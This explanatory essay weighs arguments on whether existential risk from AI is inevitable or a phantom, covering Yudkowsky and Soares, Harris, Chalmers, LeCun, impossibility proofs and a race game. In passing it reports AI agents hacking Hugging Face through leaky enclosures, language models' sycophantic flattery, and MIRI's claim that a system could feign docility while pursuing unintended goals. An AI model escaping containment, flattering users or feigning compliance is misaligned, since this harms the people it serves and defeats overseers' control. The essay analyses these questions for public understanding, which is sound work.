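# Is AI risk inevitable or a phantom? The arguments on both sides and the evidence that would decide between them

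## What "inevitable" and "phantom" mean in this debate

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI systems as capable as people, or far more capable, will cause human extinction or something about as bad. Some writers treat this danger as already on course to happen, while others think it has no real prospect of happening. The debate intensified in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies building the most capable systems, wrote that employees there "earnestly believe [AI] could kill us all by the end of the decade". *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) includes both that post and the view of LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, who isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity.

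"Inevitable" and "phantom" are the two camps' strongest words. People use "inevitable" for at least four different claims and "phantom" for five, and they regularly refute one claim believing they have refuted another.

### The harm and the chance of it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at the level of a capable person. Some definitions are more demanding. *The Problem*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied the danger for two decades, describes the leading companies' goal as AI "general enough to do anything a human can do", from theoretical physics to social life. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field, and most arguments about extinction concern superintelligence. MIRI's researchers argue that AGI would lead to superintelligence because AI systems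 able to do AI research would quickly improve their successors. I. J. Good, who wrote about this feedback loop in the 1960s, called it an "intelligence explosion", and someone can expect AGI while doubting that such an explosion would follow.

Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. MIRI's researchers describe two ways it could arise. Developers might choose a goal that omits something they care about, so that a powerful system harms whatever they left out. Or training might fail to instill the chosen goal. They compare training to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced creatures with a taste for sugar and fat, which once led people to good food and now leads them to junk food. In either case, the system could do harm without malice, just as builders destroy the crabgrass on a construction site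 without having anything against it.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) counts risks as existential if they are "comparable to or greater than human extinction in terms of their moral significance".

"Risk" is ambiguous because people use it for an unwelcome event, for the chance of that event, and for the chance multiplied by the size of the loss. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) uses the first sense when he writes "the probability of x-risk", which he tells readers means the probability of extinction by AI. He uses the third when he calculates that if mathematicians could lower that probability by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation,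 since over eight billion people are alive. He can make this calculation without believing that extinction will happen, and he writes that he doesn't know how worried he ought to be. A heavy smoker who dies at ninety in a car crash still ran a risk of lung cancer. Similarly, a person can call the risk from AI serious and expect, on balance, that nothing terrible will come of it.

### Four claims called "inevitable"

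People who call AI or its dangers inevitable may mean any of these:

1. AGI is physically possible.
2. AGI will come if people keep working on AI.
3. AGI will come whatever anyone decides.
4. Catastrophe will follow once it comes.

Physical possibility is the easiest to grant, since human brains do general intellectual work and are made of ordinary matter. MIRI's researchers also see no reason for a ceiling at the human level, and point out that transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. But many possible things never happen, such as building a town on the floor of the Atlantic.

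The claim about continued work adds a forecast. In the version held by the neuroscientist and podcaster Sam Harris, any rate of progress is enough. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, relies on speed. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he finds in the history of technology a "law of accelerating returns", an exponential trend that he thinks makes the Singularity (a transformation of human life past the point where we could recognize it) "not just likely but inevitable". But a trend in technology depends on what people choose to fund and build, so it isn't a law. Kurzweil's curve could at best support the claim about continued work. To support the claim that the Singularity will happen "whatever anyone decides", he would have to show that nobody is able to stop, which is a claim about governments and companies. The view that technologies develop by their own logic or by competition,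 largely beyond anyone's choice, is called technological determinism, and it needs separate evidence.

Even if all three claims about arrival are true, they don't imply catastrophe. In 1950, for example, a machine that could beat the world chess champion was physically possible, and programmers were going to build one if they kept trying. Suppose also that rivalry between laboratories was so fierce that no government could have stopped them. When IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, it caused no catastrophe, and people continued to play chess.

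MIRI's researchers would reply that a chess program can act only on a chessboard, whereas a superintelligence would act on the physical universe. They may be right, but their reply adds the premises that the machine would pursue something its makers didn't intend and that it would be strong enough to win. The fourth claim depends entirely on those premises, and no amount of evidence that AGI is coming can establish them.

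### What Yudkowsky and Soares claim

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, and his colleague Nate Soares are the best-known defenders of the view that catastrophe would follow. The title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a conditional, though many readers take it as a prophecy. The full thesis, as quoted in *Book Review*, is that if any group anywhere builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", and "based on anything remotely like the present understanding of AI", everyone on Earth will die. The thesis does not cover cases where nobody builds one, or where somebody builds one with very different methods and a much deeper understanding. MIRI's researchers expect that safe ways to build such AI exist in principle, but they see no realistic hope of finding them soon.

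*Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, a page on the companion website for *If Anyone Builds It*, is fairly optimistic that people could refrain from building superintelligence. It says "It's not impossible to stop" and that stopping "might not even be all that hard". It therefore treats superintelligence as inevitable only if work continues.

*So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, from If Anyone Builds It, explains that the book's title doesn't express "complete certitude" that everyone would die. It compares the title to shouting that a friend will die when you see them raising a vial of poison, even though a miracle cure is technically possible. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" if governments make no aggressive policy response in the near term.

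Critics often omit these qualifications. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, a preprint arguing that talk of extinction distracts from the power of large technology companies, sums up the book as the claim that "any superhuman AI will inevitably kill humanity". That summary leaves out the conditions about technique and understanding, and turns a high probability into a certainty. The misreading is partly understandable, because MIRI's own document also contains the slogan without its conditions. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, also recalls that Yudkowsky published a post on 1 April 2022, ostensibly as a joke, announcing a strategy of "death with dignity" and saying it was obvious that "humanity isn't going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard". A reader who first encountered Yudkowsky through that post might understandably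 overlook the book's conditions three years later.

### Five claims called "phantom"

The phrase "phantom risk" comes from an older argument about science in the courtroom. In 1993 the bioengineer Kenneth Foster and the lawyers David Bernstein and Peter Huber edited *Phantom Risk*, a volume on suspected hazards that had led to lawsuits, including video display terminals, weak magnetic fields and the morning-sickness drug Bendectin. They are credited with defining phantom risks in the book as "risks whose very existence is unproven and perhaps unprovable". Andrew Yung's note on the book gives a similar paraphrase of its first page: putative risks whose existence has yet to be proven.

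On that definition, a phantom risk might be real. But two years later Bernstein (1995), in *Breast Implants*, called the danger of disease from silicone implants a phantom risk, meaning one whose existence is "unproven, probably nonexistent". That phrase combines a claim about the evidence with a claim about whether the risk exists, and much of the AI dispute depends on treating the first as if it established the second.

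The editors knew that science can identify a hazard but can never prove complete safety. They also had a partial remedy, which Richards (1994), in his review *Phantom Risk*, explains with Bendectin. About 30 million women took the drug. Some 1.5% of all babies have severe birth defects, so about 450,000 of those women would have had an affected child even if the drug did nothing. A headline with that number would frighten people, but researchers can compare women who took a drug with women who didn't. When large, well-controlled studies find no difference, any remaining risk must be very small. Nobody can do this for extinction by superintelligence, because there is no exposed group to compare with an unexposed one and the event could only happen once. The AI danger therefore fits the 1993 definition quite well, but the method that showed Bendectin's risk to be tiny or absent can't be used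 for it.

In the AI debate the charge of chasing a phantom can mean five things.

Calling AI risk a phantom can mean that the feared machine is impossible. The psychologist Steven Pinker comes close to this view when he objects to treating intelligence as a single quantity that extends from animals through people to an all-knowing machine. In a passage quoted in Alexander's *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, he argues that any intelligent system is "good at solving some problems but not others" and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander answers that successive AI models have plainly become more intelligent in the everyday sense, and that he is worried only about this continuing past the human level. Pinker's point rules out omniscience, but not a machine that beats people at research, persuasion and strategy while remaining bad at something else.

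"Phantom" can mean that superintelligence is too remote to worry about. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), who reject nearly all the objections they survey in *AI Risk Skepticism*, found sceptics who put it hundreds or even thousands of years away. Some more recent sceptics object to a particular date instead. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, disagrees with Coxon "around timing" in a passage reproduced in Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*.

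Calling AI risk a "phantom" can mean that capable AI would be harmless because it would have no tendency to work against people. El Louadi points to sycophancy, the habit language models have of flattering users and agreeing with them, which he reads as "excessive deference to human cues", the opposite of a drive for power. MIRI's researchers think this is weak evidence, since a system can act docile when that is convenient.

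A sceptic may instead mean, as LeCun does, that AI would be controllable, which people often confuse with harmless. According to *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026), he told an audience in Seoul on 12 October that developing AI under proper safety standards is safer than building jets. The comparison doesn't imply that AI is harmless, since a badly built jet can kill its passengers. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Forlini reports that LeCun has "zero concerns" about such incidents, which he calls "totally preventable". He says the agents did what people had asked of them, and the enclosures meant to hold them were "leaky and horribly designed". If he's right, the incident isn't a sign of rebellion, but it still counts against "harmless", because capable AI did damage when people built the controls badly.

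Finally, the charge can mean that the claim is too vague to test. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu complain that Yudkowsky and Soares's book lacks the evidence its title would lead a reader to expect. The three run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, so they have a commercial interest in the outcome of this debate. Talking Points Memo similarly criticizes people who work in AI for exchanging estimates of the probability of extinction with no framework for assigning them. The danger could be real even if both complaints are sound. A critic who thinks nobody can say anything testable about superintelligence also has no basis for predicting that it will be easy to control.

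### Where the participants stand

The views in this debate are easier to sort by two questions than by the words "inevitable" and "phantom". The first is whether anyone will build AI at or above the human level, and the second is whether it would be dangerous if they did. The people discussed below don't all have the same kind of AI in mind.

Stuart Russell wrote the most widely used AI textbook, and MIRI quotes his 2023 testimony to the US Senate. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor regard AI as an ordinary technology, comparable to electricity. *AI Ethics*, from the University of Texas teaching project Ethics Unwrapped, shares Yudkowsky and Soares's alarm at the recklessness of the race but not their hope of stopping it. LeCun thinks large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, are not a viable path to human-like intelligence, as he argued in a Paris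 lecture covered in Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). He is working on a different design that builds an internal model of the physical world. Marcus dismisses extinction by 2030 but is also critical of the industry. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), he writes that AI is "already causing harms" and that "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" have made matters worse.

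| | Will anyone build it? | Is it dangerous if they do? |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Yes, unless governments intervene; "not impossible to stop" | Lethal to everyone, with anything like current methods |
| Ethics Unwrapped | Doubts that anyone can delay it for long enough | Cannot judge, because the experts disagree so much |
| Harris | Yes, at any pace of progress | Yes, gravely |
| Russell | "Potentially at some time in the future" | "Potential catastrophic risks", up to extinction |
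| LeCun | Not with language models; perhaps with other designs | No, given proper safety standards |
| Marcus | Nothing of the kind Coxon fears "anytime soon" | Many real risks; extinction by 2030 is a fantasy |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | AI will grow more capable, but spread slowly | Manageable, as with earlier technologies |

Hardly anyone in the table holds a pure version of either view. Yudkowsky and Soares think people can prevent doom, although critics treat them as predicting that it is inevitable. LeCun, the most dismissive of the group, is trying to build more human-like AI. Both views can also be partly true. AGI might be certain to arrive if work continues, even if extinction by 2030 is a phantom. A danger that is a phantom in the 1993 book's sense, meaning unproven today, might also turn out to be real.

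A little arithmetic shows how far apart the two questions are. The chance of catastrophe from such AI is the chance that someone builds it multiplied by the chance of catastrophe given that they do:

P(catastrophe) = P(built) × P(catastrophe | built)

Suppose an engineer is 90% sure that AGI will arrive this century and thinks it has a 1% chance of causing disaster if it does. Her overall estimate of the risk is 0.9%. Her colleague thinks AGI has only a 10% chance of arriving by then but a 90% chance of being lethal if it does, which gives 9%. In this invented example, the colleague doubts that AGI is coming but estimates a risk ten times higher than the engineer's.

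## The argument that human-level AI will arrive whatever the pace

Sam Harris thinks the first factor in that product, the chance that somebody builds AGI, is close to 1, and he thinks so without forecasting a date. Harris, in *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, told his audience that anyone who doubts superintelligent AI must find something wrong with one of three assumptions. Harris was speaking at a TED conference in June 2016, and the assumptions were these:

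1. Intelligence is information processing in physical systems.
2. People will keep improving their intelligent machines.
3. Humans don't stand at the peak of intelligence, or anywhere near it.

Harris gives a reason for each. He supports the first by pointing out that human brains are made of atoms. He expects people to keep improving AI because they value intelligence so highly and want cures for Alzheimer's disease and cancer. He thinks only a catastrophe such as a nuclear war, a pandemic or an asteroid strike would stop them for good. To argue that humans are not at the peak of intelligence, he draws a line with a chicken near one end, ordinary people further along and the mathematician John von Neumann beyond them, and he finds it overwhelmingly likely that the line continues far past von Neumann. He argues that speed alone would be enough to put machines ahead of people, since a machine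 no cleverer than a team of researchers at Stanford or MIT, but running a million times faster than a brain, would do 20,000 years of their work in a week.

Harris argues that the pace is irrelevant, because "any progress is enough to get us into the end zone". His argument doesn't require Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to continue. For the same reason, he calls it a "total non sequitur" when researchers reassure people that such AI is 50 or 100 years away. A long wait doesn't contradict any of the three assumptions. He adds that nobody knows how long it will take to make superintelligence safe, but that concerns preparing for it rather than whether it will arrive.

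Harris is right that evidence for a long wait isn't evidence that human-level AI will never arrive. But his assumptions don't show that it will arrive, because he gives no reason to think that attempts to build it will succeed. If intelligence is physical, a machine could have it, and if people keep improving their machines, they will keep trying to build one that does. Whether humans are near the peak of intelligence matters only for what could happen beyond the human level.

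### Chalmers's version

The philosopher David Chalmers had already worked out a more careful argument. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, starts from I. J. Good's feedback loop, in which the first machine to surpass people at every intellectual task, machine design included, would be "the last invention that man need ever make". Chalmers writes "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. He then argues:

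- There will be AI before long, absent defeaters.
- If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, absent defeaters.
- If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after, absent defeaters.

Chalmers concludes that, absent defeaters, there will be AI++ (superintelligence) before too long. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. His examples are disasters, a lack of interest, and deliberate prevention, and he thinks motives are more likely than disasters to get in the way. He doesn't count everything that might prevent superintelligence as a defeater, because that would make the conclusion nearly trivial. If researchers try for centuries in good conditions and fail because the problem is too hard, their failure counts as evidence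 against the argument.

Chalmers gives two arguments that human-level AI will come. The emulation argument is that the brain is a machine, a system of parts that interact according to laws, and that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to approximate its behaviour. The simulation would be human-level AI. The evolutionary argument is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to do the same much faster. Chalmers admits that evolution may have needed an enormous amount of luck, or a history too complex for anyone to duplicate.

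To get from AI to AI+, Chalmers relies on what he calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction isn't obviously extendible, since doing it better doesn't produce more intelligent children. Neither is brain emulation, because past a certain point a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent. But programmers can usually improve a program or a learning algorithm, and he expects that AI will come from such a method or soon lead to one.

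The final step, to AI++, is Good's feedback loop. Its main assumption, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, is that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If every system can build a successor that is more capable by at least some fixed factor, capability grows at least exponentially with the number of generations. With a factor of 1.1, a hundredfold increase takes at most 49 generations. If each generation also works twice as fast as the one before and the first takes two years, an infinite series of generations would take four years, though Chalmers notes that physics rules out an infinite series.

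The argument depends on δ not sinking towards 1. Chalmers considers the possibility that a 10% gain in one generation leads to a gain of only 5% in the next, then 2.5%, and so on. Each machine would be better than its predecessor, but the series would level off about 21% above where it began.

### From steady progress to arrival

The same levelling off could happen below the human level. Call human ability 100 and suppose that today's machines score 50. If each new generation halves the remaining gap to 90, the scores run 70, 80, 85, 87.5 and so on. Progress never stops, which is all Harris asks for, but the machines never reach 90, let alone 100. "Any progress is enough" is true only if the gains don't shrink in this way.

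There is no physical reason to expect a ceiling at 90, since human brains already operate at 100. A particular method might still have a ceiling. LeCun thinks language models do, so he is working on a different method. Anyone who expects AGI to come regardless is therefore counting on researchers to find another method when one stalls.

In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) generalizes this bet as the technological completion conjecture. The conjecture is that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", people will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". He reasons that general advances in instruments and understanding can eventually make a neglected route to a capability so easy that a tiny effort is enough.

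Bostrom points out two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but so difficult that it stays out of reach however long people work on it. The machines stuck below 90 would be an example, if no other method did better. Or people could have developed a capability but never do, even though they continue with other research, as would happen under a lasting worldwide ban on AGI. The conjecture supplies the premise that Harris left out, but it is unproven. It also covers only whether people obtain a capability, and Bostrom says explicitly that they may obtain one and never use it.

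The ceiling example treats progress as smooth. Research also depends on breakthroughs that nobody can schedule, and for those it helps to think in terms of a hazard rate, the chance per year that an event happens given that it hasn't happened yet. If H(T) is the total of the yearly rates up to year T, then

P(AGI by year T) = 1 − e^(−H(T))

Here are three invented cases, all starting at 2% a year:

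| Yearly chance of AGI | Within 50 years | Within 100 | Within 200 | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 2% | 63% | 86% | 98% | Certain in the limit |
| Falls to a half by year 50, a third by year 100, a fifth by year 200, and so on | 50% | 67% | 80% | Certain in the limit |
| Shrinks by 3% a year | 40% | 47% | 49% | About 49% |

Harris is right if the rate is constant. A lower rate would only delay AGI, and the probability that it arrives would still approach certainty given enough time. He is also right if the rate falls slowly, as in the middle row. But in the bottom row the yearly rates add up to only two-thirds, however many years you include, and AGI is slightly more likely never to arrive than to arrive. In all three rows people keep working forever and always have some chance of success, so those conditions aren't enough to make AGI inevitable. The yearly chance must also not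 fall too fast, and Harris gives no evidence about that.

The pace also matters because the longer AGI takes, the more time there is for one of Chalmers's defeaters to prevent it. Suppose there is a 0.5% chance each year of a disaster that ends research for good. A project that needs 50 years of work then has a 78% chance of being finished, while one that needs 200 years has a 37% chance.

### Is human-level AI mathematically impossible?

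Some critics think the yearly chance of human-level AI is zero. Landgrebe and Smith (2025), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, now in its second edition, argue that AGI is impossible "for mathematical reasons". Jobst Landgrebe founded a German AI company, and Barry Smith is a philosopher at the University at Buffalo. Their Buffalo colleague William Rapaport, a computer scientist, reconstructs the first edition's argument in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023). In his account, they hold that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software, which requires a mathematical model that predicts how the system will behave. They argue that nobody can build AGI because the brain is a complex system, and no complex system can be modelled in this way.

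Landgrebe and Smith call a system complex if its behaviour depends on more than its last step or two and if describing it by averages loses information. Conversation is an example. They argue that we can explain some of what happens when two people talk, but can't build a model that predicts what will happen. They also deny that the brain is a machine of any kind, so they reject the first two steps of Chalmers's emulation argument, that the brain is a machine and that people will be able to emulate it.

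Rapaport replies that they have shown only that AGI is impossible in practice with current mathematics, not that it is logically impossible. They write that complex systems don't meet the conditions for "any known type of mathematical model", but their conclusion requires ruling out the unknown types too. This reply gives Harris only limited help, because he predicts that people will actually build the machine. He would be wrong if that stayed impossible in practice forever, even if it were logically possible.

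Rapaport makes a stronger objection when he asks why the model has to be so accurate. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to have the reliability that comes from mathematical proof. Human drivers don't have it, and a car that had fewer serious accidents than human drivers do would be good enough. Rapaport also distinguishes emulation, which reproduces how a system does something, from simulation, which only has to produce the same results and is all that AGI needs. Evolution also counts against Landgrebe and Smith's argument, because it produced human brains without a predictive model of anything.

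Machine learning doesn't require engineers to write down a model of the brain either. Landgrebe and Smith reply that adequate training data for human language don't exist, because there is no stable distribution to draw them from. Another group of critics argues that AGI is out of reach even with perfect data.

### Is it too hard to learn?

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, imagine an engineer called Dr. Ingenia. She can draw as many examples as she likes of situations paired with the ways humans behave in them. The examples contain no errors, and she can use any learning method, including methods that nobody has invented yet. Her task is to find a program *A*, no longer than a fixed limit, that meets a low standard:

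Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

Here *s* is a situation, B_s is the set of things a human might do in it, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and *n* measures how complex the situations are. The fraction is the success rate of a program that picks behaviours at random. Ingenia's program only has to beat that rate by a margin ε that doesn't shrink too quickly as situations become more complex.

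Van Rooij and her colleagues claim to prove that this task is NP-hard. No known method solves NP-hard problems in a manageable time as the inputs grow, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. So van Rooij's team thinks it "astronomically unlikely" that any system built in the next few decades will be anything like a human mind. They accept that human thinking is a form of computation, which is close to Harris's first assumption, but they deny that people can build whatever is possible in principle. They quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that flying pigs are also possible in principle.

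The proof tries to show by reduction that anyone who could do Ingenia's task could also solve a problem already known to be hard. In that problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance, you receive strings of bits labelled 0 or 1 and must decide whether some short, efficient program predicts the labels perfectly or whether no short program does noticeably better than a coin flip. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies a gap in this step. The reduction works only if Ingenia's method can learn from any data that a computer could efficiently generate, but she only needs a method that can learn from human behaviour, which is far more orderly. A chess player's moves, for instance, follow the rules of chess. The proof establishes that no efficient method can learn every pattern, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

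Guerzhoy tests the proof by replacing "human behaviour" with the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection used to train image classifiers. The same mathematics then implies that learning to classify those photographs is intractable, although neural networks learned to do it years ago. It would also rule out learning to separate dark images from bright ones. This seems to refute the proof as it stands, but it doesn't show that AGI is feasible. Guerzhoy agrees with van Rooij and her colleagues that nobody has proved AGI inevitable.

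Guerzhoy's later paper, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), adds a version of the evolutionary argument. Guerzhoy reasons that if no physical process could tractably produce beings with human-level language, then their appearance on Earth was an exponentially unlikely event. He would sooner doubt the standard assumption that NP-hard problems have no efficient solutions than accept that. But he acknowledges that however rare such an event was, only the planets where it happened would have anyone on them to wonder about it. Even if the argument holds, a process could be tractable in the mathematician's sense and still cost more than any company or government could ever pay. Evolution took place across a whole planet, and according to Bostrom the oldest undisputed fossils are about 3.5 billion years old.

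### Does "smarter than humans" mean anything?

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of the magazine *Wired*, objected in a 2017 essay that intelligence has many dimensions. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of acorns, and a calculator is better at arithmetic than anyone alive. Kelly thinks that without a single scale, nothing can be smarter than humans in general. He is attacking Harris's picture of a line running from the chicken through von Neumann and beyond, and Chalmers's step from AI to AI+. Pinker makes a similar objection, but Kelly goes further by calling the comparison itself meaningless.

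Stuart Russell answered him in *Human Compatible* by pointing to chimpanzees, which probably have better short-term memory than people for sequences of digits. That advantage hasn't protected them from humans, who are better at the things that decide which species controls the other. So a machine wouldn't have to exceed people on every dimension to matter.

Chalmers had already given a more technical reply in 2010, when he restated his argument without the word "intelligence". He assumes that systems with more of some capacity G, such as the ability to program, are proportionately better at creating systems that have G. He also assumes that a large enough increase in G always brings some increase in another capacity H that people care about, such as the ability to do science. If people can build a system with more G than they have, both capacities will explode unless something prevents it.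 Kelly's objection then becomes a question about how closely G and H are correlated. Chalmers concedes that this question is open, and that a correlation may be more plausible for the capacity to do science than for the capacity to be happy.

### Growth beyond the human level

The philosopher David Thorstad is willing to assume that AI will come close to human intelligence, but he disputes Chalmers's last step, from AI+ to AI++. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he argues that an intelligence explosion needs growth so fast and sustained that only very strong evidence could make it credible. At 2% annual growth, intelligence would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. In one of Bostrom's models, it does so in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Fast growth often fades. A well-known 1960 paper projected that world population would become infinite by 2026,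 but population growth later slowed.

Thorstad's best evidence concerns research itself, which he compares to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. In the 1950s, drug companies won approval in the United States for more than 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s they were getting less than one. Chipmakers kept Moore's law going from 1971 to 2014 by putting vastly more money and labour into research, even as its productivity fell eighteenfold. AI researchers would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problem rather than from whoever is working on it.

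Thorstad adds that a single bottleneck can limit the speed of a whole process. If you can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole becomes at most ten times faster. Factories, mines and power stations are likely bottlenecks, and so are the laws of physics, since the transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom. More computing power may also improve performance less than people expect. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, researchers found that exponential increases in computing had produced only linear gains in performance. The number of transistors in the best circuits grew 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would call today's computers 33 million times more intelligent than those of 1972.

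Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis by observing that Alan Turing was only somewhat better at design than the average person, but designed a computer where the average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries remained, so we can't infer from it whether returns stay high through many rounds of self-improvement. He adds that it conflates intelligence with skill at design, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and still couldn't have designed a computer.

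These are good reasons to doubt an explosion of many orders of magnitude, but weaker reasons to doubt a smaller one. A tenfold speed-up in research would be a very large change even if it went no further. Thorstad's comparison with linear gains also depends on the choice of measure. He challenged his opponents to produce a measure of performance that grows exponentially, and a serious candidate now is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI system can complete.

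His argument is only about what happens after AGI, but his evidence also bears on its arrival. If useful ideas become harder to find, the yearly chance of reaching AGI could shrink, as in the bottom row of the table. Chipmakers made up for falling productivity by spending more, and AI companies can do the same for as long as their budgets keep growing. AI systems that do research themselves might also keep the yearly chance up. None of the arguments above shows which of these opposing effects will be larger over a century or two.

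### Testing a prediction without a date

One working AGI would confirm the prediction that AGI will come if people keep trying, but no single year without it could refute the prediction. Landgrebe and Smith's position is the reverse, since one machine would refute it and no amount of waiting could prove it. The University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022) responded to Elon Musk's forecast that AI would surpass human intelligence by 2025 and said this wouldn't happen, "not by 2025, not ever!" Anyone could check the claim about 2025 within a few years, but the claim that it will never happen can't be settled if it is true.

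Chalmers lists several forecasts that gave dates. Good predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and in 1996 Yudkowsky predicted a singularity by 2021, an estimate he later dropped. Neither prediction came true. These failures count against the methods behind the forecasts, such as extrapolating from computer hardware, but they don't weaken Good's argument about machines designing machines. Chalmers's own claim is easier to test than Harris's because "within centuries" at least sets a limit. He also wrote that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, or by 2040, but thought it more likely than not before 2100.

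A prediction can be useful even without a date. Bostrom gives the example of a traveller whose position after one hour is hard to guess, though you can be confident that she will have reached her destination after five. That confidence depends on knowing where she is going and that the road leads there, whereas people still disagree about whether AI research will lead to AGI.

Years without success can still be evidence that continued work won't produce AGI. Suppose someone is 90% sure that it can, and thinks that if it can, the chance is 2% a year. She should be about 77% sure after 50 years of full effort without AGI, 55% sure after 100 years, and 14% sure after 200. Years lost to a war or a ban wouldn't count, since nobody was trying. But if she holds, like Harris, that any pace will do, she can always say that the yearly chance was lower than she thought. At 0.1% a year, a century of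 failure would lower her confidence only from 90% to 89%.

She would learn more, and sooner, by watching how much each generation of AI improves on the last. If the improvements shrink, or each one takes more research than the one before, that is evidence of a ceiling or a fading rate. Researchers can measure both trends within a few years, though they would still have to judge whether a slowdown affects one method or all of them.

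## Whether people could decide not to build it

The yearly chance of AGI also depends on whether anyone is still trying to build it. Harris assumes that only a catastrophe could stop people for good, while Chalmers says they might choose to stop.

The first argument for Harris's assumption is that the builders expect to gain a great deal. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) calls for governments to block AGI, but it describes the forces behind AGI as strong. Companies hope to automate human labour and capture a significant part of the world's economic output, which is about $100 trillion a year. Governments talk in public about economic and scientific leadership, but Aguirre thinks they privately see AGI as a possible military revolution comparable to nuclear weapons. Each company and country also believes it would be the best steward of the power AGI would bring.

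That last belief lets a laboratory race to build AGI while fearing the result. It can reason that if it doesn't build AGI, someone more careless will. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay published in December 2025, James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, finds this reasoning throughout the industry. He writes that "Speed becomes safety, and caution becomes recklessness" as companies justify going faster by pointing to China, to Meta's freely released models or to some unknown rival.

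### The race as a game

A simple game shows when this reasoning works. Two developers, which could be companies or countries, each choose whether to race or hold back. Winning is worth 10 points, losing to the rival costs 10, and a catastrophe costs each of them 100. Suppose a developer racing alone can afford to be careful and runs a 2% risk of catastrophe, while two developers racing each other cut corners and run a 5% risk. If both race, each is equally likely to win. These are the average payoffs, with yours first:

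| Catastrophe risk 2% or 5% | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 0, 0 | −11.8, 7.8 |
| You race | 7.8, −11.8 | −5, −5 |

The lone racer's 7.8 comes from a 98% chance of gaining 10 and a 2% chance of losing 100. Whatever your rival does, you do better by racing. Your rival is in the same position, so you both race and get −5, although you could both have had 0 by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it can happen even if neither developer is greedy or stupid.

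Now suppose both developers believe the danger is much greater, at 20% for a lone racer and 25% for two:

| Catastrophe risk 20% or 25% | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 0, 0 | −28, −12 |
| You race | −12, −28 | −25, −25 |

If your rival holds back, you now do better by holding back too. With these stakes, racing alone stops being the better choice once the risk passes about 9%. But if you expect your rival to race, you still do slightly better by racing too. Both developers holding back and both racing are outcomes that can last, and which one happens depends on what they expect of each other. Holding back is the better choice if you think there is more than a 20% chance that your rival will.

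Developers have to share the fear, though. One powerful developer who believes the lower risk estimates can start a race, because it will race whatever happens. Rivals who believe the higher estimates can foresee this and will reluctantly join.

This matters for a common reply to the claim that China will build superintelligence if America doesn't. In *On Inevitability* (2026), the software engineer Fernando Borretti argues that if Americans can understand why building it would be catastrophic, so can the Chinese, and neither side has an interest in destroying itself. He's right that both can hold back in the second game. But Chinese leaders have to actually believe in the danger, not just be capable of understanding it, and Washington has to know that they believe in it.

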